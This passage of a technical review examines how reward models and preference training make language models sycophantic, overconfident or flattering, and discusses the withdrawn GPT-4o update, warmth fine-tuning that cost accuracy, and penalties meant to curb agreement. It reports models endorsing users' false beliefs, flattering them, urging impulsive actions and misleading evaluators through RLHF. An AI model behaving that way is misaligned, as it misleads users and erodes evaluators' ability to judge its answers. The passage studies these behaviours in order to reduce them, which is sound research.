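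Reward models can also learn preferences that raters don't have. On the rewritten pairs, the five exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from imbalances in their training data. If better answers happen to contain more technical terms, a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves.

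#### Confidence and agreement

The clearest result for a conversational move concerns assertive phrasing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. They compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When an answer was wrong, every reward model usually scored the plain version higher. When the right answer had the hedge, the reward models picked it over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for dropping hedges even when it was likely to be wrong.

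This doesn't show that raters caused the bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites a study in which people didn't share such a bias. The reward models may have learned it from data in which hedged answers were also worse.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They used only questions for which the reward model had already given the right answer the top score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the reward model, agreeing with the user scored higher than the right answer on 24% to 63% of questions. The four newer models did better than an older one, but two of them still scored agreement higher on more than 40% of the questions.

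#### Warmth, repetition and style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that took the same position in opposite styles. The six systems tested, two reward models and four general models acting as judges, tended to favour cold, formal wording over warm. The answers concerned values such as religion and family, so a reply to someone in distress might score differently. The preference for confident wording was also weaker than in Fein and colleagues' results, and was clear mainly in GPT-4.1-Mini. Hedging may seem more fitting on values questions, which have no agreed answer, than on arithmetic.

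In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used three reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The preferred answer had the higher share of words from the question in about 55% of pairs, more bold text in 65% to 67%, and more exclamation marks in 52% to 68%. Since the answers also differed in content, repeating the question's words may not have affected the models' choices at all.

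Reward models respond to some features that users would struggle to name. Fein and colleagues found that scores correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some models. A stock phrase could therefore score well simply because it is typical of a model whose answers were common in the preference data.

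Developers who replace human raters with general language models may introduce different preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50% and the reward models were close to the human figure. An assistant could therefore learn from model-written feedback to praise questions, even if people don't care for the praise.

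### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out what training does with a reward gap once it exists. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's score. RLHF looks for new probabilities π that raise the average score without straying too far from the old ones:

maximise E_π[r] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

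E_π[r] is the average score under the new probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far they have moved and is zero if nothing has changed. The optimisation strength, β, sets how cheaply the model can move. A higher β means more pressure to score well. The best solution is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × w(y) / Z, where w(y) = e^(β × r(y))

Z is the average of w over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this solution into the objective gives (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term being subtracted is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

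Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer contains a move and 0 if it doesn't. The move's frequency after training is the weighted average E₀[g × w] / Z, where E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting its original frequency, E₀[g], gives

change in frequency = (E₀[g × w] − E₀[g] × E₀[w]) / Z = Cov₀(g, w) / Z

The expression in brackets is a covariance, and Z is always positive. Training therefore makes a move more common exactly when the move correlates positively with the exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's answers.

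The derivation doesn't refer to truth or agreement, so the result also holds for "great question", a bulleted list or any other countable move. It requires only that the move correlate with reward. If answers with headings tend to be more complete and the reward model gives complete answers higher scores, headings will become more common even if they don't affect the score themselves. Finding that a move became more common after training therefore doesn't show that anyone liked it.

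#### A worked case

For a move that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem takes a simple form:

odds of the move after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight of answers with the move and m₀ is the average weight of those without it. If the move adds a fixed amount Δ to the score and is unrelated to everything else in the answer, then m₁ / m₀ equals e^(β × Δ).

If a move appears in 30% of the starting model's answers (odds of 0.43) and raters prefer it 55% of the time (a gap of 0.20), training at strength 5 multiplies the odds by 2.73. This raises them to 1.17, so the move appears in 54% of answers. Training at strength 10 multiplies the starting odds by 7.44, which raises the frequency to 76%.

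| Raters choose the answer with the move | Reward gap | Frequency at strength 1 | At strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 96% |

A rater who prefers responses containing a move 55% of the time would probably not be aware of the preference, and a study with 100 pairs would usually miss it. Yet under strong optimisation, even this small preference is enough to turn an occasional phrase into a habit. Strong optimisation also removes a move that raters slightly dislike.

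The calculation describes where training would end if it reached the best solution, but real runs usually stop short of that. A model that never makes a move can't be rewarded for it, so a move that starts with a frequency near zero hardly changes. Stronger pressure can also make a move less common when weaker pressure would make it more common. Suppose that every answer with a move scores 1, while answers without it score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the rest of the time. The move has the higher average score, and at strength 0.5 its frequency rises from 30% to 34%. At strength 2 it falls to 7%, because training then strongly favors the rare answers that score 3. The difference in average reward reliably predicts whether a move will become more or less common only when the pressure is weak.

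### Testing the prediction on agreement

The theorem covers any move, but Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement with false beliefs. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

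Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers call this positive reward tilt. It was slightly more common when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user offered a guess. The share was similar for the smallest and largest reward models.

They then applied selection pressure without training, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the kept answer sided with the user more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt. The tilt thus predicted the direction of the change, consistent with the theory. They had measured the tilt on answers from different models, so the prediction didn't just describe the same data.

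They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy after it. This result fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because it comes from only one pair of models from an open-source project, and the researchers didn't control the training.

The models that wrote the answers were also given two different instructions, one to support the user and one to put accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the supportive answers may have sounded more assertive or encouraging, and that the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. If so, some of the tilt towards agreeing answers comes from the moves rather than from the agreement itself. Rewriting both sets of answers in the same tone and scoring them again would be a simple check.

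Most prompts favoured correction, which is easy to lose sight of. On the other 60% to 70%, the same optimisation would make a model less sycophantic. The overall effect of training depends on how large the gaps are, how often the starting model sides with the user and how many real conversations resemble the prompts with positive tilt. (The next section covers a penalty, derived from the theorem, that would stop agreement from rising.)

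### What changes in trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave early evidence that RLHF can raise people's approval of answers without making the answers more accurate, and can make people worse at judging them. On question answering, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the model was trained with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The increase came mainly from evaluators accepting more wrong answers, which is the harm that a test for unearned trust is meant to detect.

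These models are old, and the experiment compared whole answers, so it can't show whether people were misled by assertive phrasing, better-constructed arguments or something else. A model trained against a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward were responsible.

#### Repetition and formatting

Shinoda and colleagues then trained models on the pairs their reward models had chosen. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the assistant on pairs of answers without scoring new ones during training. Their setting corresponds to a strength of 10 in the notation above. The table shows averages per answer for Google's Gemma 2 before and after training on pairs chosen by each of the three reward models.

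| Feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words taken from the question | 0.27 | 0.27, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.42 | 0.50, 0.24, 0.39 |
| Bold markers | 14.8 | 21.2, 18.6, 19.8 |

Bold text increased with all three, partly because the answers got longer. Exclamation marks fell in two of the three cases. Repetition hardly changed, even though 55% of the preferred answers had more of it. The worked example would have suggested a large increase, but this training made only one pass through the data, repetition is a matter of degree, and a longer answer tends to dilute it. This mismatch is a reason not to treat the table of predicted frequencies as a forecast.

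#### Confidence at each stage

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked language models' confidence through the stages of training. One family it studied was Tülu 3, an open set of models whose developers published a version after each stage. The researchers asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers to which it gave an average probability of at least 95% per token.

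| Version | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong share of near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After example conversations | 13.2% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO on preference data | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards from a checking program | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Near-certain errors rose at every stage, so preference data can't be the whole explanation. They quadrupled after training on example conversations, before the model saw any preference data, and rose again when the reward came from a program that checked answers. Preference training added the most errors of any stage, but the stages also differed in data and amount of training.

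These figures measure the model's probabilities, not its wording. A model can write "I'm not sure" with near certainty about which word comes next, or "definitely" when several answers were almost as likely. The results give reason to suspect that assertive phrasing also increases, but checking this would require counting the phrases. The next section describes a run in which RLHF alone left confidence unchanged.

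#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

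Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance wasn't yet part of these checks.

OpenAI's account supports the idea that user approval can select for validation, and it comes from people who could inspect the training. But it is an early assessment of several changes made together, including changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the shift toward validation. It didn't publish a comparison in which only the thumbs-up signal differed, so we can't tell from this case how much any one change contributed.

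### Other places a move can come from

Some evidence suggests that preference training is not the source of these moves. The most direct is Kou and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that preference training reduced matching of informal English in all 10 families of open models. If this holds for other kinds of style, a chatbot that copies its user's slang does so despite preference training. Reward models also gave low scores to warm wording, which suggests that preference training doesn't select for friendliness either, at least on questions about values.

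Pretraining is another possible source. People write "great question" and "I'm sorry to hear that" in interviews, forums and customer service, and a model trained on such text can produce these phrases before any rater has seen its answers. Training on example conversations can then make them routine. If the writers of those examples open every reply with sympathy, the model will learn to do so regardless of how raters respond.

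Developers also give written instructions that ask for some of this behaviour. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. When a language model grades responses, an instruction like this can become part of the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one version of the model with grading rules that emphasised it and another with rules that suppressed it.

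After 1,000 training steps, emphasising a value that the researchers had picked as likely to increase inappropriate agreement raised it by an average of 2.95 percentage points. Emphasising randomly picked values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The increase is modest, but it occurred without any human rater.

The text supplied with a question can change a model's manner without any training. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update by editing the system prompt before restoring the old model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A developer who sees more agreement after adding a memory feature should test the model without that feature before attributing the change to the reward model.

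### Which moves remain untested

The evidence for different kinds of wording stops at different points. The table leaves out causes other than preference training.

| Wording | Raters | Reward models | Models after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim | Weak preference that depends on who rates | Score it above correction on a large minority of questions | More common in one before-and-after comparison |
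| Assertive phrasing | No controlled comparison | Score it above hedged wording on factual questions | More near-certain errors, but no count of phrases |
| Praise mixed with agreement | About an even split | Close to people, but general models as judges favour it | No separate count |
| List formatting and bold text | Favour lists | Favour both | More bold text |
| Repeating the question's words | More trust in one small test | Slightly more of it in preferred answers | Almost no change |
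| Copying the user's style | No test | No test | Less matching of informal English |
| Warm tone | No controlled comparison | Mostly score cold wording higher | No count |

None of these studies isolated reflection of feeling, hedged empathy, validation of a feeling, blanket disclaimers, claims of candour, apologies without correction or decorative citations. Paraphrase is also untested, because a count of repeated words misses it. The theorem gives a condition that must hold for training to make these moves more common, but nobody has measured whether it holds for any of them.

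An evaluator can make a first estimate without training anything. They sample many answers to each question from the model as it was before preference training, label the moves in each answer, and score the answers with the reward model. They then weight each answer by e^(β × r), where r is its reward score, and calculate each move's share of the total weight. If "I can't know how this feels" appears in 10% of the answers but those answers have 25% of the total weight, the theorem predicts that training will push the move's frequency towards 25%. When the training strength β is high, a few top-scoring answers have most of the weight, so the estimate needs a large sample.

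### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training shows whether a move became more common, and a few extra training runs can show why. Tülu 3 would be a good place to start because its developers published the intermediate checkpoints and the training data.

1. Give every checkpoint the same questions with known answers, phrased as users would phrase them, and no system prompt. The pretrained version needs a few sample exchanges to show it the format.
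2. Label the moves without knowing which checkpoint wrote each answer.
3. Starting from the checkpoint that has seen only example conversations, train one copy on the original preference data.
4. Train a second copy on the same pairs, with the preferred answer chosen at random.
5. Train a third copy on pairs edited so that the move appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers, with the content unchanged.
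6. Compare how often each copy makes the move, separately for right and wrong answers.

If the move is already frequent before step 3, it came from the example conversations or the pretraining text. If it increases with the original data but not with random preferences, the raters' choices contributed to the increase. If the increase disappears in the third copy, where the move is balanced, the model had learned the move because responses containing it tended to win. If the increase remains, the move was probably accompanying something else that raters liked, such as longer or more complete answers, and balancing the data again won't remove it.

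Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 independent answers from each copy, and more if several answers come from the same question. Researchers should also repeat each training run with a different random seed, since two copies can differ by chance. Running the comparison at two optimisation strengths would test the theorem further, because a move with a positive reward gap should usually become more common as the strength rises.

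The separate counts for right and wrong answers matter because training can change how well a move predicts a correct answer, as well as how often the move appears. Suppose an assured tone is twice as common in a model's right answers as in its wrong ones before preference training, and almost equally common in both afterwards. Users who had learned to rely on the tone would go on trusting it, though it would now give them little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

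## Changing the model and checking for side effects

A developer who has traced a move to one stage of training can try to train it out. But training on style can also change the content of the answers, or replace one move with another. The clearest evidence that it can change content comes from researchers who did the opposite and made models warmer.

### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a friendlier manner affects accuracy by fine-tuning five models (GPT-4o, a small and a large Llama model, Mistral Small and a Qwen model). For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. The new replies contained more empathy, validation and informal language, so the training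 taught several moves together. The original and warm versions of each model then answered open-ended questions with known answers.

| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 500 | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories (MASK) | 125 | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 500 | 4.9 points |

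The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* both give a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. In an example on the Oxford page, the researchers asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin, while its warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the escape.

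Adding a sad remark to the question widened the gap in error rate between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. Remarks expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference, and remarks expressing deference to the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher. Testing only questions without such remarks or suggestions would have understated the increase in errors for upset or mistaken users.

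Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school maths, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

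The most useful check was cold fine-tuning, in which the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. Error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Retraining on these conversations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth.

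A system prompt that asked the original models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects, but when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in the Qwen model and 12 in the large Llama. It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use, because messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question, and commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

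### How much of the loss comes from warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the decline. They repeated the training with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. They also trained a control on the original replies, with no change of tone. The table averages their published accuracy scores across the three models.

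| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 68% | 55% | 60% |

The control lost about as much accuracy as the warm version, and more in maths. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training conversations, which have many turns, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions.

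Their result seems to contradict the result of the cold fine-tuning, but the two controls differ. In the earlier study, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies, while the replies in the new control came directly from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier. Imitating an older model could lower a newer model's accuracy regardless of tone. A control in which the same model rewrote the replies without changing their tone would help settle this, but neither study has one.

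The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues found their losses in open answers and almost none on a multiple-choice test. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with Perez and colleagues' opinion test, which has no right answers, so Shi's results can't contradict the finding that warm models endorse more false beliefs.

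Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports both sides. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version all the replies were warm, and in the other the tone varied by type of task. With this data, most of the losses in maths and general knowledge disappeared, which fits their explanation. But the all-warm version lowered a score for honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and the models trained on varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The honesty test has only 125 questions. The varied replies were also deliberately firm with users who wanted agreement, so they may have differed from the warm replies in content as well as tone.

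Together, the studies suggest that warmth training can make open-ended answers less accurate, especially for users who are sad or mistaken, but that the data used in any fine-tuning can also damage a model. A developer who compares only the original model with the retrained one can't tell whether the warmth or the data caused the damage.

#### Selective empathy

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a model could be warm only where warmth is useful. In their "selective empathy" system prompt, they instructed the model to answer factual questions directly, offer a sentence or two of acknowledgement on emotional topics, and correct wrong assumptions. They compared this prompt with a minimal one that ruled out emotional language and with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to be warm everywhere.

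| Measure | GPT-4o-mini: minimal / warm / selective | Llama 3.1 8B: minimal / warm / selective |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 73% / 62% / 75% | 66% / 69% / 70% |
| Medical exam questions | 76% / 73% / 76% | 55% / 43% / 62% |
| Common misconceptions | 82% / 81% / 83% | 74% / 58% / 80% |
| School maths | 92% / 85% / 90% | 39% / 65% / 36% |
| Sided with the user's opinion | 93% / 92% / 91% | 96% / 95% / 89% |
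| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.7 / 4.3 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 4.7 / 3.6 |

On every accuracy test in the table except Llama's maths, selective empathy preserved accuracy better than warmth everywhere did. The warm prompt raised Llama's maths score by 26 points, probably because its detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its work. Part of GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop in general knowledge may be a scoring artefact, since the test required an exact match and could have marked a friendly paraphrase wrong.

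Sycophancy stayed high with every prompt. Even with the best one, which put accuracy first and tone second, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 77%. These rates overstate the user's influence, because they include cases where the model would have picked the same option anyway. The selective empathy prompt also made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did, even on counselling questions. The model seems to have followed the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" even when people needed some.

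### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

If the problem is that training rewards agreement, a developer can change the reward without changing the tone. Shapira and colleagues derive such a change from their theorem on how training amplifies agreement. Their correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward for each answer that endorses a user's false belief.

Without the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀, the average weight of the agreeing answers divided by that of the correcting ones. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−β × λ). The odds therefore stay where they started when

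e^(−β × λ) × m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ, and applying no penalty where training would already reduce agreement, gives

λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

This is the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models whose agreement doesn't rise, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty also leaves the agreeing answers in the same order relative to one another, because they all lose the same amount.

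The right penalty can depend on the strength of training. In the earlier example, every answer with a move scored 1, while the others usually scored 0 but occasionally 3. If the move is agreement, the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.40 at strength 0.5 but zero at strength 2, because the rare corrections that score 3 already outweigh agreement. Calculating a penalty for every question is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all questions that contain a false belief. Agreement then holds steady on average but can still rise on some questions.

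The penalty also leaves existing sycophancy in place. A model that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before training will still endorse 30% afterwards.

The hardest part is detecting agreement. The developer needs to know both that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the mistake. Another language model could judge this, as could a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. But users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one just through what it includes or leaves out. Even a few missed cases matter, because training favours answers that keep their full reward.

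In an invented example, the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so the penalty is 0.41. The detector misses one agreeing answer in ten.

| | Agreement after training at strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76% | 96% |
| Penalty with a perfect detector | 30% | 30% |
| Penalty with a detector that misses one in ten | 42% | 74% |

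At strength 10, the kind of agreement that the detector misses rises from 3% to 64% of answers. A detector that looks reliable on the starting model's answers can therefore fail on the trained model's answers.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a signal for agreement from a reward model's scores reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. The same formula would work for any move a program can count, though a model could avoid the penalty by rewording the move.

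### Replacing one habit with another

Even with a perfect detector, training can shift to some other feature that the reward model likes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use that name for what happens when a correction removes the reward for one feature and training favours a related one instead. They demonstrated it by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write shorter answers:

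corrected score = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the answer / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four copies at each setting.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
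| Right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident. It also became worse at expressing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so RLHF alone didn't cause these side effects. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

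Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that a length penalty further discourages hedging, because hedges add words and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, even when they are right. But they didn't test this directly, and they measured the probability the model gave when asked for one, not how assertively it phrased ordinary answers. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy. The size of that loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29% to 52% with the heavier penalty.

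The penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave up a right answer when challenged. But length and agreement were linked in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Pushing models to be brief could therefore make some of them more likely to endorse the user.

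#### Why a fixed set of answers can't detect it

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of prewritten answers. They may find that length no longer affects its scores and that it still picks the better answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can tell whether the correction will remove a bias or replace it. What matters is how the trained assistant's answers change:

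| Quality of the trained model's answers | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof constructs four cases with the same test answers, reward model, correction and true quality scores. They differ only in the starting assistant, particularly in which features tend to occur together in its answers. After training, one case is a success, one is an improvement with a side effect, one is a substitution and one is an overcorrection. For example, if an assistant's short answers also tend to be its confident ones, rewarding brevity will also make its answers more confident, though it may not do so with another assistant.

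The result concerns fixed answers, so a developer can safely reuse the same questions as long as the changed model writes new answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring both the quality of those new answers and their other unwanted features is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

One published method subtracts the part of a reward model's score that length predicts. Across a mixture of questions, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model that picks the best answer compares answers to the same question. Within single questions, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. On maths problems, the accuracy of one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

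Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Many of the methods may work well, but none of the works reported enough to show that its method improved answers without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve reported better answers after training or selection but didn't track the other features needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether answers improved.

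### Editing the preference pairs

Another remedy is to correct the data that the reward model learns from. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add an exaggerated version of it. In a pair about exercise, for example, the rejected answer might gain a paragraph of flattery. They then trained reward models further on the new pairs, with the other answer still marked as better.

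The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with most human raters on the researchers' test pairs.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The method worked best where the reward models' preferences had been furthest from people's. The models already favored sycophantic answers slightly less than people did, and lists about as much, so training them further against these features overcorrected. The rises are small for a test with 100 pairs per feature and could partly be chance.

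The pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the exaggerated feature appears only in losing answers. This teaches the reward model to penalize the feature, when the aim may be to teach it to ignore the feature. Balancing the feature across winning and losing answers, as in the checkpoint comparison, would avoid this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their corrected reward models scored almost the same as the originals on a standard benchmark. But that benchmark uses fixed answers, and they didn't train an assistant with the corrected models, so their results can't show whether an assistant would flatter less or what it might do instead.

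### Rewarding calibrated wording

A developer who wants to remove unfounded assertiveness has to keep it where the model has good grounds. One approach is to reward the match between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. A standard measure is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability that an answer conveys, q, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

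p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by conveying its real chance of being right.

For ordinary wording, q should be the probability readers infer. If readers take a plain answer to mean a 90% chance and a hedged one to mean 50%, as in the earlier example, the model scores better with plain wording when its chance of being right is above 70%, and with a hedge below that.

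Used alone, this reward has the side effect of letting a model avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A perfectly calibrated answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is zero. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The expected total becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

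The reward requires questions with known answers, so it can't directly teach a model how confident to sound about career decisions or personal conflicts. It may also encourage the same hedges that a reward model penalises. Adding a length penalty would discourage hedging further.

### Instructions from users

Users can try to stop a model from using one of these moves by giving it a standing instruction such as "don't flatter me". The closest evidence on whether this works is from experiments with system prompts, which also come before the conversation. However, developers write system prompts, and models may follow them more closely than users' instructions.

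These experiments suggest that users can't count on an instruction to work the same way in every model. Shi and colleagues' accuracy-first prompt raised the share of opinion questions on which Llama didn't side with the user from 4% to 23%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's share only from 7% to 11%. Instructions about tone also changed maths scores, which few users would think to check. A request for short answers might remove useful hedges along with the padding, but the length experiment trained the model rather than instructing it, so it doesn't show that a request would have the same effect.

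A user can see that the compliments have stopped but usually can't tell whether the answers have become less accurate. Developers who offer ready-made personalities should therefore test each one as they would a new model, and also test the instructions users write most often.

### Re-testing the changed model

The procedure below applies to any of these remedies. It starts before the change because a developer who waits until afterwards to choose what to measure can easily overlook the feature that got worse.

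1. Choose the features to track and set limits for how much each may change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Add refusals and the moves that the model already makes.
2. Train a control in the same way but without the correction. For a penalty, this means the same training with the penalty set to zero. For new example conversations, it means replies that the same model has rewritten without changing their style. Train several copies of each version.
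3. Have the original model, the control and the changed model write new answers to the same questions. Use mostly open questions, and ask each one plainly, with a sad remark, with a wrong belief and with both. Put the remark before the question in some cases and after it in others, because Shi and colleagues found that its position affected accuracy.
4. Mark the answers and compare the models question by question. Suppose that the change turns 12% of answers from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 points. About 590 questions give an 80% chance of detecting this. With a separate set of questions for each model, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 per model.
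5. Label the moves without knowing which model wrote each answer, and recalculate their likelihood ratios. A hedge may be as common as before but no longer appear mainly in wrong answers.
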